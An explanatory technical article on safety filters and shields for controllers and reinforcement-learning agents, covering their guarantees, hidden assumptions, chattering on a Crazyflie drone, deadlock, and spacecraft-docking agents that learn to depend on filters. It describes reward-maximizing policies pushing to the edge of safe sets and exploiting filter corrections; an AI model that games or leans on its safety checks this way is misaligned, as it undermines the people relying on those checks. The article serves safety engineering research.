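# How unrestricted optimizers behave against safety shields and filters

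## What a safety filter does and what its guarantee assumes

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system it controls. It checks every action the controller proposes, lets through those it classifies as safe, and replaces or corrects the rest. Engineers use safety filters on cars, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking exoskeletons. Different fields have reinvented the idea under different names, including "shield", the usual term in computer science, and "run time assurance" (RTA) in aerospace engineering.

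*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona blacked out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a filter then less than two years in service, predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

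A safety filter is attractive because it lets the controller pursue its task without restraint while the filter takes care of safety. In the extreme case, the controller is an unrestricted optimizer, trained only to maximize a score, with no limit on how hard it does so. Whether a fixed filter still keeps the system safe after such a controller has had thousands or millions of attempts to get past it depends heavily on how exact the filter is.

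### The loop

The control loop has four parts. The environment, which control engineers call the plant, is whatever the controller acts on. Its condition at a given moment is the state, such as a car's position and speed. The task policy, or performance controller, reads the state and proposes an action, such as a throttle setting. The safety filter checks the proposed action against the state and determines what the system executes. If the filter rejects the proposal outright, a fallback controller takes over, which is a simpler, trusted program used only to keep the system safe. The executed action changes the state, and the loop repeats. An intervention is counted each time the filter changes the proposed action.

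Many task policies come from reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of machine learning. After each action, the learning program receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy (the rule that maps states to actions) to collect more reward over time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

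Learning by trial and error is a problem where errors can do serious harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that a learner has to try actions to discover their consequences, and that even a trained policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones. Designers can subtract reward for dangerous behaviour or cap its expected cost, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. A filter blocks the unsafe action itself, and *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) notes that it can do so both during and after training.

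### Why avoiding failure states is not enough

Suppose the only rule is that a car must not hit a wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule, but nothing the driver does will prevent the crash, so a filter that waits until then to step in is useless. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no rule now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

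A simplified car, which Hobbs and colleagues use throughout their tutorial, makes the distinction exact. Let $d$ be the car's distance to the wall and $v$ its speed towards it, and suppose full braking reduces the speed by one unit per unit of time. Stopping from speed $v$ then takes a distance of $v^2/2$, so the car can still avoid the wall exactly when $v^2 \le 2d$. At distance 2, the highest safe speed is 2. At distance 0.5, it is 1, so a car travelling at 1.5 there has not crashed yet but will hit the wall even under full braking.

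The states with $v^2 \le 2d$ form a safe set, which means that none of them is a failure and that each has an available action that keeps the system in the set. Control theorists call the second property control invariance, and they call the largest safe set the viability kernel. The safe set depends on the brakes as well as the wall, so weaker brakes shrink it even if the wall stays in the same place.

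For a system with finitely many states, a computer can find the largest safe set by working backwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the method with a delivery drone that flies over a grid among buildings, in wind that may push it off course. The algorithm first marks the states in which the drone has crashed. It then marks every state from which the wind can push the drone into a marked state whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region.

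Real machines have continuous positions and speeds, and often many variables. For these machines, the exact calculation becomes too slow to run in real time, as Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. Designers therefore use either a smaller safe set that they can verify or an estimate of the largest one. An estimate may include states outside the true set, in which case the filter will allow some actions that it should stop.

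### The main designs

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the actions that are safe in the current state, and the policy picks one. This requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. Engineers can attach a post-shield to almost any learner, but the learner may credit a reward to an action that never took place. Shields usually rely on a finite, simplified model of the environment, whereas the filters that Oh and colleagues study work on the original and often continuous states.

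The Simplex architecture switches between the task policy and a fallback controller. At each step it predicts the next state under the task policy's proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through; if not, the fallback controller acts instead. The fallback can be crude. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single manoeuvre, similar to what pilots are taught, in which it rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Designers must also decide when to return control to the task policy. A latched switch stays with the fallback until a separate release condition holds. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the predicted state is safe again, which can cause rapid alternation between the two controllers, called chattering, near the boundary of the safe set.

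Other filters make the smallest correction that preserves safety. They rely on a control barrier function $h$, a measure of remaining margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge; for the car, $h = 2d - v^2$. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and may not shrink at all on the edge. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the proposal, by solving a small optimization problem (a quadratic program) at every control step. Take the car with $\alpha(h)=h$ and a policy that always demands full acceleration. At distance 2 and speed 1, the car gets half the acceleration the policy demanded. At distance 0.5 and speed 1 it gets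 full braking.

Predictive filters check each action by simulation, so they don't need a description of the safe set in advance. They simulate the task policy's action for one step, followed by the fallback controller for a fixed period. The filter accepts the action only if the whole simulated path avoids failure and ends in a small terminal set that the designers know to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft in a holding circle. If the check fails, the system follows the fallback path that passed the check one step earlier. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose as bringing potentially unsafe learned controllers, and humans, into safety-critical systems.

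Such filters test whether the fallback would succeed, which Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". As a result, they may override a task policy that would have stayed safe by itself. A variant called gatekeeper reduces this problem by searching for the longest time the task policy can keep control before the filter must switch to the fallback.

### The guarantee

The guarantee reads as follows: if the system starts in the safe set, every executed action keeps it there, whatever the task policy proposes.

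The proof is short. The filter passes an action only if every state that can follow lies in the safe set. Otherwise it substitutes an action that meets this condition, and the definition of a safe set guarantees that one exists. The next state is therefore in the safe set, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof does not depend on the task policy, its training or its goal, so Oh and colleagues state their result for any sequence of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces during training. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter becomes no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they replace the controller.

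They also simulated something close to the worst case for the simplified car, a controller that always commands full acceleration towards the wall. They ran it behind two switches and two smallest-correction filters, each with its safe set either written out in advance or found by simulation. All four filters confined the car to much the same region. In this sense, the theory covers even a controller that takes no account of safety.

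A filter's guarantee still holds if its safe set is smaller than the largest possible one, but the filter then blocks some harmless actions, which reduces performance. Oh and colleagues reserve the term "perfect" for a filter that changes an action if and only if the action would leave the largest possible safe set. An approximate filter makes errors. False alarms block safe actions without invalidating the proof, but a missed detection does invalidate it, because it lets the system leave the safe set. False alarms can still do damage in practice. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

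Some shields promise only a low probability of failure, because no action in a windy or crowded environment is free of risk. Such a shield accepts an action if the safest possible behaviour afterwards would keep the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps below a threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the designers want the total chance of failure over four steps to be at most 10 per cent. Any policy that takes the one risky action at most once meets this limit. However, the shield allows the risky action at every step, because cautious behaviour from then on would always keep the remaining risk within the limit. A policy that never becomes cautious can therefore take the risky action every time and exceed the limit. Similarly, ten accepted actions that each carry a 5 per cent chance of failure together carry about a 40 per cent chance of at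 least one failure. The guarantee therefore does not hold for every task policy, even when the shield's model is flawless, and it fails for exactly the policies that profit most from risk.

### What the proof takes for granted

The absolute guarantee has no such gap, but it depends on a safe start and on five other assumptions about the world outside the proof.

1. The model of the system is correct, or its error stays within a valid bound. Real machines deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues state plainly that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance to the model, wind for instance, and to demand that the safety condition hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. The guarantee then covers everything within that size and nothing beyond it.

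2. The sensors report the true state. With a failed navigation unit, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added monitors that stop it from acting when a supporting subsystem fails, which removes that danger and, for as long as the fault lasts, the protection as well.

3. The fallback works. The brakes must brake as hard as the calculation supposes. For predictive filters the forecast of the recovery must also be accurate, and forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

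4. The specification covers the harm. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that its model labels "collision". It cannot ensure that the vision system recognizes the obstacle, and it offers no protection against a dangerous state that the model labels harmless. Separate filters for separate harms may also conflict: an aircraft that must avoid both the ground and a forbidden zone may deal with the ground first and cross into the zone.

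5. The checks are fast and fine enough. Digital filters decide at intervals and do not reconsider in between. Predictive filters test a simulated route at a finite number of points, and the real route could leave the safe set between two of them. In the simulation of the simplified car, one filter's predicted recovery route did cross the safety limit, an effect of how the algorithm looks one step ahead, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest a buffer to absorb it.

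The guarantee also assumes that the filter's own software is correct. Advocates of Simplex address this by keeping the switching logic simple enough to verify.

The proof treats all task policies alike, but in operation the policy determines which of these assumptions are tested, and how often. Suppose the car's brakes are 5 per cent weaker than the model assumes, and the filter is a switch with no buffer. A driver who never exceeds half the permitted speed will never notice the error. A policy that earns reward for reaching the wall quickly has reason to drive at the permitted limit in every episode, and the first time the filter brakes at the last modelled moment, the car hits the wall. With correct brakes, the same policy could drive at the limit forever without harm. Evidence from actual systems is needed to establish how far the guarantee still holds when the policy is a strong optimizer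 and one of the assumptions is slightly wrong.

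## A drone held back at a boundary: boundary-hugging and chattering

A policy that maximizes reward tends to finish at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the reward keeps rising towards the forbidden region. From any point inside the safe set, a small step in that direction is both permitted and profitable, so no interior point can be the best one. The best permitted point therefore lies on the edge. In symbols, let $R(x)$ be the reward for being in state $x$, and let $h(x)\ge 0$ describe the safe set, with $h=0$ on its edge. At the best point,

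$$\nabla R(x) = -\lambda\,\nabla h(x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\nabla$ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. Since $h$ increases inwards, the equation means that the reward increases fastest straight out of the safe set. The number $\lambda$ is the rate at which the policy would gain reward if the designers loosened the limit slightly. A policy that operates at or very near the edge is boundary-hugging.

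None of this applies if the reward peaks inside the safe set, because the policy then settles at the peak and the filter rarely has to intervene. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained policies on tasks of both kinds. In one simulation, a moving point had to reach a target at 1.8 metres, with the safety limit at 2 metres, and the policy stayed safe just by moving to the target. In another, the shortest route for a simulated car ran through a forbidden disc, and an unfiltered policy completed fewer than 2 per cent of its episodes without a violation. Whether an optimizer pushes against the filter thus depends on where the designers put the reward, and a filter is most useful in tasks where the reward draws the policy out of the safe set.

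### One limit, two filters

Behavior at the edge also depends on how the filter intervenes. For example, suppose a machine moves along a line with a limit at 1.00. It starts at 0.95, and its policy proposes moving forward by 0.10 at every step. With a Simplex switch, the fallback controller moves the machine back by 0.10. A smallest-correction filter instead shortens any move that would cross the limit so that it ends at the limit.

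The switch rejects the first proposal because it would take the drone to 1.05, and the fallback moves the drone to 0.85 instead. The next forward move is safe, so the switch allows it, and the drone reaches 0.95, where the cycle repeats. The switch therefore overrides every second step, and the drone swings back and forth, which is called chattering. The correcting filter moves the drone to 1.00 and holds it there, overriding every step because the policy keeps proposing to go further.

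Now add an error. At each step the machine drifts forward by an extra 0.01 that the filter's model does not include.

| Step | Switch, no drift | Correcting filter, no drift | Switch, drift | Correcting filter, drift | Correcting filter, drift, limit set to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.86 | **1.01** | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | **1.01** | 1.00 |
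| 3 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.88 | **1.01** | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | **1.01** | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | **1.01** | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | **1.01** | **1.01** | 1.00 |

With the correcting filter, the drift pushes the drone past the limit immediately and at every later step, because the filter keeps ordering a return to 1.00 and the drift adds 0.01 each time. The switch works until the sixth step. Its crude fallback moves the drone well clear of the limit, which happens to leave room for the error, but the drift shifts the cycle until the switch approves a move that it calculates will end at exactly 1.00 and that actually ends at 1.01.

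The last column shows the standard remedy, constraint tightening, in which the designers give the filter a stricter limit than the real one. With the filter's limit at 0.99, the machine comes to rest at 1.00. This margin is enough only if the drift stays within 0.01 a step. With a drift of 0.02, the machine would sit at 1.01 again, and with no drift it would stop at 0.99, even though it could safely use the remaining 0.01.

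The policy in this example is fixed. If it kept training behind the switch, it would learn to propose 0.05 once and then stay put, because that yields more reward than swinging between 0.85 and 0.95. Training with the filter in place can reduce chattering.

### Measuring the oscillation

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, made an early measurement of chattering on a real machine. Earlier work had described the problem only qualitatively. They flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, and set its controller to track a side-to-side wave that reached 1.5 metres in each direction every ten seconds. The filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres of the centre and below half a metre per second, so the task required twice the permitted distance and, at its fastest, almost twice the permitted speed. The controller was a linear-quadratic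 regulator, a standard design that involves no learning, but it pushed against the limits in the same way as the policy in the example above.

Their filter was predictive. Twenty-five times a second, it looked for a sequence of ten actions that would keep the drone within its limits and end in a known safe region, whatever the model error up to a stated bound. Many sequences may pass this test. The usual filter picks one that minimizes

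$$J_1(x_k) = \lVert \pi(x_k) - u_{0|k} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_k$ is the current state, $\pi(x_k)$ is the action that the controller proposes, and $u_{0|k}$ is the first action of the planned sequence. Although the plan extends ten steps into the future, only the correction to the first step counts. The filter therefore leaves the controller alone until the last moment, when only a large correction will do. That correction pushes the drone away from the limit. From its new position the controller's next proposals are safe again, so the filter approves them, and the drone returns to the limit.

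On the Crazyflie, this cycle produced an oscillation averaging 16.3 centimetres from peak to peak. By the researchers' measure, the commands also changed nearly twelve times as fast as they did without a filter.

A filter can chatter even when its model is accurate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also simulated a cart balancing a pole, under one engineered controller and two trained with reinforcement learning. The one-step filter still chattered, although its model of the cart was very accurate.

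Chattering wastes motion and can also undermine the safety guarantee. The proof covers model error only up to the bound, which the researchers obtained from test flights by steering the drone along waves of various sizes and frequencies and recording the largest discrepancy between the predicted and actual state. Those flights may not have included rapid command reversals. If the filter causes such reversals and the drone responds in a way the model does not capture, the error may exceed the bound, and the proof no longer applies. The Crazyflie flights do not show this happening. The error bound was large and the speed limit strict, so the filtered drone never came close to the position limits.

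The proposed solution changes what the filter minimizes. In place of the single correction, it adds up the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

$$J_M(x_k) = \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\,\lVert \pi(x_{j|k}) - u_{j|k} \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_{j|k}$ is the state that the filter predicts for $j$ steps ahead, $u_{j|k}$ is the action planned for that step, and $w(j)$ is a weight. The experiments used $w(j)=0.85^j$, so the tenth correction counted a little under a quarter as much as the first. With $M=1$ the formula reduces to the old one. With a larger $M$, a plan that avoids a small correction now but requires a large one later scores badly, so the filter starts to slow the drone earlier and more gently. The filter predicts the later proposals by simulating the controller on its model. The safety conditions stay the same and the new formula only chooses among plans that meet them, so the old proof still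 applies.

With $M=10$, which is 0.4 seconds of foresight, the oscillation fell from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The averages over five flights were as follows.

| Filter | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Overall size of corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| $M=1$ | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| $M=2$ | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
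| $M=5$ | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| $M=10$ | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |
| $M=1$, with a penalty on rapid changes | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |

The last column shows that the filter with the smoothest flight intervened more than twice as often as the one that chattered most. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much trouble a policy causes at the boundary, so it makes sense to report the size of the corrections as well.

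### Gaps between checks

Chattering also arises from the gaps between a digital filter's checks. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on another Crazyflie in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. The drone hovered above the floor while its policy constantly demanded thrust equal to 95 per cent of the drone's weight, which would make it sink. A smallest-correction filter had to keep the combination of height and vertical speed inside an ellipse.

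Such a filter limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Thrust changes the drone's speed at once but its height only afterwards, so when vertical speed is zero, thrust has no immediate effect on the margin defined by the ellipse. The filter then allows any thrust the policy proposes. A filter that checked continuously could constrain thrust again an instant later, but a digital one holds the approved command for a full interval, long enough for the drone to cross the edge. The filter then becomes active again and forces the drone back, and the cycle can repeat.

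In the experiment, the filtered thrust swung rapidly between 14 per cent below hovering thrust and 37 per cent above it. The lowest thrust was almost three times as far below hovering as the policy had demanded. The drone left the safe set. This is stronger evidence than the side-to-side flights because chattering and a real breach occurred together on hardware, under a policy that pushed only gently against the limit.

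Better tuning of the ellipse would not have removed the weak point. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, show that a filter must have such points whenever a single smooth function describes a bounded safe set and the commands act on the machine in the same way in every state. Many physical systems fit that description. They also worked out how much tightening a digital filter needs. If the filter uses the condition $\dot h \ge -a h$, with $a$ a positive constant, their result amounts to a margin $d$ of at least

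$$d \;\ge\; \frac{L_\pi M_h}{a}\,\hat e(\Delta t).$$

The term $\hat e(\Delta t)$ bounds how far the state can move between two checks, and it grows with the interval $\Delta t$. $M_h$ bounds how strongly a command can affect the safety margin, and $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the filtered command can change when the state changes slightly.

Chattering increases the required margin because a command that jumps from one extreme to the other over a tiny change of state makes $L_\pi$ very large. In a simulation with a single safety function, the chattering made the margin so large that no tightening was feasible. When Brunke and colleagues described the safe set with two overlapping functions, whose weak points lie in different places, the chattering stopped, and margins of 0.0002 and 0.0007 were enough at 10,000 checks a second. At a more practical 100 checks a second, the tightened sets left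 the filter with no permissible command in some states. An untightened version still behaved well in simulation, though without a guarantee. On a real quadrotor at 60 checks a second, a filter with one function oscillated and broke its limit, while a filter with two functions kept the drone inside.

### Noise

Sensors add random errors, and near the boundary a small error can change the filter's decision. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a paper on Simplex systems, describes how slight fluctuations of the state near the boundary repeatedly switch the safety condition on and off, which degrades performance and wears out the actuators.

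Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, quantifies the effect in a simulation where a vehicle moves at 6 metres per second towards a boundary 9.3 metres away and its policy constantly pushes it forward. The position readings have a typical error of 10 centimetres, and the speed readings 0.3 metres per second. The filter controls the rate at which the acceleration changes, so it must calculate its command from the position, speed and acceleration together, and the noise in the readings passes directly into the command.

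Two standard smallest-correction filters each kept the vehicle safe in only 64 per cent of 50 runs. Adding a margin of 5 centimetres raised this to 100 per cent but barely reduced the chattering. The total of all changes in the command stayed near 2,180, equivalent to some 340 full swings from one extreme to the other in 6.5 seconds. Malik's method averages the safety condition over the recent past without delaying the command. With the same margin, it also reached 100 per cent, and the total fell to 20.9.

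These results come from a single author's preprint and one simulated system. Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, which is high for a policy that repeatedly returns to the boundary. The comparison does establish that safety and smoothness are separate properties, since a margin can keep a system safe while its motors receive violent commands. Those commands may in turn produce the model errors that the margin was supposed to cover.

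### Deadlock

A filter can also stop a system short of its goal, which engineers call deadlock. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a target behind a wide obstacle. At the obstacle, the filter cancels the policy's forward push and nothing moves the robot sideways, so it stays there, with the safety guarantee intact. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analyse smallest-correction filters attached to controllers that would always reach their goal unfiltered. They prove that the unwanted resting points lie only on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly offsets the controller's motion. Some of these points are unstable, so a small disturbance frees the system. Others attract the system from every nearby starting point, even in some safe sets with a simple convex shape. In one of their examples, with an irregular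 obstacle, a stable resting point of this kind exists for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. Changing how early the filter begins to restrict the approach, through the function $\alpha$, does not remove a resting point. Sue and colleagues also name deadlock as a possible drawback of their filter when task and safety conflict strongly.

### What the remedies cost

A longer horizon addresses the cause of chattering in predictive filters without weakening the proof, but it requires more computation. In the cart simulation, looking 2, 5 and 10 steps ahead increased the time for each decision by about 7, 22 and 60 per cent. The filter must also run the controller on predicted future states. This is easy with a neural network but impossible with a human pilot, so the designers would need an approximate model of the pilot. As the flights showed, a longer horizon also makes the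 filter intervene on more steps, although more gently.

A simpler idea is to penalize rapid changes of command directly. In the Crazyflie flights, this halved the rate of change, but the ten-step filter did far better with fewer corrections. The penalty also applies when there is no danger. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave the simulated cart a fast but safe path to follow, the one-step and multi-step filters did not change it, while the filter with the penalty altered it considerably. A policy behind such a filter therefore loses performance throughout the task, even where it could optimize without risk. The penalty also increased computing time by 45 per cent.

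Smoothing the sensor readings before they reach the filter introduces delay. The smoothed position of a vehicle approaching a wall lags behind the real one, so the vehicle may already have crossed the limit while the filter still computes a positive margin. Malik tested a version in which the smoothing removed the command from the safety condition, and it failed in every run. That design is an extreme case, so its failure doesn't show that all external smoothing fails. But his own method has a milder form of the same problem. Its proof guarantees only that the vehicle stays within a slightly enlarged set, which extends further past the real limit as the smoothing gets heavier, so the designers still have to add a margin. A variant with more delay kept the vehicle safe in only 92 per cent of runs.

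Margins are the most general remedy, since they protect against drift, noise and gaps between checks, but they reduce performance. Sue and colleagues trained a filter that estimates how safe each proposed action is and replaces any that scores below a threshold. With perfect estimates, the right threshold would be zero. In the car simulation, raising it made the policy safer but reduced its reward. They then applied the method to a soft robotic limb that was not supposed to bend more than 30 degrees. Their best model of the limb was typically wrong by about 15 degrees, and they had to set the threshold at 90 to make the filter work, which they describe as very conservative. One remedy that Brunke and colleagues tried on their falling drone had a similar drawback. They replaced the ellipse with a smaller region bounded by straight lines, which excluded a large part of the states that had been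 safe. The chattering disappeared, and although the drone strayed slightly outside the smaller region, it stayed within the original one.

Designers can also spread the intervention out instead of moving the limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that filters built directly on a safe set typically intervene only at its boundary, and adds a single parameter that sets how aggressively the filter intervenes. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation of the filter. The formal guarantee applies only to the exact version and assumes that disturbances stay within a known bound.

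None of these measures removes the policy's incentive to approach the limit. If the designers tighten the limit, the best permitted point moves to the new edge and a maximizer moves there too, as the machine in the example did when it came to rest at exactly 1.00. A margin that covers typical errors may be enough for years if the policy seldom visits the edge, but a policy that operates there at every step will eventually encounter the largest error the system can produce, so its margin has to cover that error.

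## Simulated spacecraft docking: when agents come to need the filter

An agent trained behind a filter learns to act while the filter corrects its unsafe proposals. It may then do well with the filter on but markedly worse with it off, which is called dependence. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on simulated control tasks and tested them with and without the filter to find out how often this happens.

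Hamilton and colleagues designed the study to address weaknesses in earlier work. When they tried to replicate published methods for safe reinforcement learning, they found comparisons in which only the new method started from easier positions or had its settings tuned. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared. Many papers also reported a single training run, although results can vary widely with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They therefore trained ten agents, each with a different seed, for every combination they tested.

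### The tasks and the training

The simplest task is to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. In the other two, a small spacecraft has to dock with another, either in a plane (2D) or in full space (3D). It starts at rest 100 to 150 metres away and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If it arrives faster, it crashes. On the way in, it must also observe a speed limit that falls with distance:

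$$v \le 0.2 + 0.00205\,d,$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $d$ the distance in metres. This allows about 0.46 metres per second at 125 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. The filter enforces the speed limit, but the agent has to find the dock and do the last of the braking itself.

The agent earns 1 point for docking and loses 1 point for crashing, drifting beyond 200 metres, or using too much time or thrust. It also gains a little for every metre of approach. Because later rewards count for less, the agent has a reason to hurry, which pushes it up against the speed limit. The pendulum's reward, by contrast, peaks at the upright position, deep inside the safe set.

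The researchers used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from what the current policy has just done. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from stored experience and gives extra credit for trying varied actions. They combined these with the same four types of filter as in the simplified-car simulation: switches and smallest-correction filters, with the safe set either written out or simulated. Finally, they compared five ways of training:

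1. without a filter and without any deduction for speeding;
2. without a filter, but with a deduction of at least 0.1 for every step over the limit;
3. with a filter and no deduction;
4. with a filter and a fixed intervention penalty, which was 0.001 per intervention in docking and 1 on the pendulum;
5. with a filter, while the learning algorithm recorded the executed action in place of the proposed one.

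The pendulum had only one type of filter and four of these training methods, which brings the total to 88 combinations.

### With the filter on and off

After training, the researchers froze each policy and ran it 100 times with and without the filter. They called an agent dependent if its success rate and total reward dropped significantly when they switched the filter off. The table gives averages for the PPO agents that trained behind the switch with a simulated safe set.

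| Task | Intervention penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps corrected per run, filter on | Steps in violation per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | no | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 of 483 | 148 of 176 |
| 2D docking | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 of 605 | 148 of 415 |
| 3D docking | no | 0.50 | 0.44 | 153 of 388 | 152 of 215 |
| 3D docking | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0 of 722 | 1 of 704 |
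| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

In 2D docking without a penalty, the agents docked in 92 per cent of runs with the filter and 34 per cent without it. The unfiltered runs were also much shorter, because the craft rushed in and broke the speed limit on more than 80 per cent of steps. On the pendulum, the agents never triggered the filter, so removing it made no difference.

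The 3D agents trained without a penalty docked in only half their runs with the filter on, and turning it off lowered that rate only slightly. They also broke the speed limit on 152 of 215 steps. An agent can therefore pass a test based on docking success and still be unsafe without its filter.

### Why the agent does not learn to slow down

The filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals from the agent. Suppose the craft is already at the speed limit and the agent proposes to accelerate. The filter brakes instead, the craft stays within the limit, and the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to the proposal to accelerate. The agent never experiences the speeding or the crash that its proposal would have caused, so it does not learn to avoid that proposal. With the filter off, it makes the same proposals and the craft carries them out.

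An intervention penalty gives the agent a reason to propose actions that don't trigger the filter. In 3D docking with the penalty, the filter intervened only about once in a thousand runs. In 2D docking behind the same type of filter, the agents still triggered it 108 times a run, possibly because the penalty was so small. At the discount rate the researchers used, docking one step later reduces the docking reward by about 1.1 per cent. Close to the dock, that reduction is about eleven times the penalty for one intervention, so an agent that saves even one step by relying on the filter gains more than it loses. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the penalty and left its size to future work. Other methods use a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

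Agents can come to need a filter without training behind one. The study's appendix includes agents that trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for speeding. In 2D docking, the switch with a simulated safe set raised their success from 0.27 to 0.73. That gap of 0.47 is not much smaller than the 0.58 of the agents that trained behind the filter without a penalty. The agents trained without a filter meet Hamilton and colleagues' criterion for dependence, since they perform far worse without it, even though the paper states that dependence can arise only in agents trained with a filter. Neither group received any information about the speed limit during training, because the filter concealed the violations of the agents trained behind it and the other agents were not penalized for theirs.

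### How the type of filter matters

The PPO agents in 2D docking had the following success rates with the filter on and off.

| Filter | No penalty: on / off | Penalty: on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, safe set written out | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Switch, safe set simulated | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| Smallest correction, safe set written out | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| Smallest correction, safe set simulated | 0.96 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.77 |

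Agents trained with the smallest-correction filters had the highest success while the filters were on and, without a penalty, the largest drops in success when the filters were turned off. These agents stayed close to the safety boundary. A craft that flew straight in at exactly the speed limit would need about 310 steps from a typical starting point. The unpenalized agents with the written-out safe set took 327 steps, and the filter corrected 288 of them. Such an agent can command full thrust and let the filter set the speed.

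Hamilton and colleagues recommend the switch with a written-out safe set as the best filter to train with. They argue that a switch leaves the agent more freedom to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas continual small corrections give the agent many near-identical experiences. Another reason may be that each intervention by a switch sets the agent back more, because the fallback interrupts the docking approach.

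Even with the recommended filter, agents trained without the penalty did not learn to obey the speed limit. They appear independent of the filter in the table, at 0.85 and 0.83, but when run without it they exceeded the limit on 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty did so on about one step per run.

### Why the answer is "sometimes"

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on a filter. They write that training with a filter always carries this risk, but some agents in the same group became dependent and others did not, and the random seed determined which. A penalty made dependence less likely.

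The published averages do not show how many agents in each group were affected. The researchers cite the large standard deviations as evidence that the agents differed. But for success, any yes-or-no result with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47. The standard deviation would be the same if three or four agents always docked and the others never did, or if all ten docked about a third of the time.

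The study contains another measure of chance. For each of the four types of filter, the researchers trained a separate group of ten PPO agents without a filter or a speeding deduction. These groups should have differed only by luck, but their unfiltered success in 2D docking ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. A difference of 0.2 between two groups may therefore be due to chance. Comparing the same agents with the filter on and off is more reliable, and drops of 0.6 or 0.7 are hard to attribute to chance.

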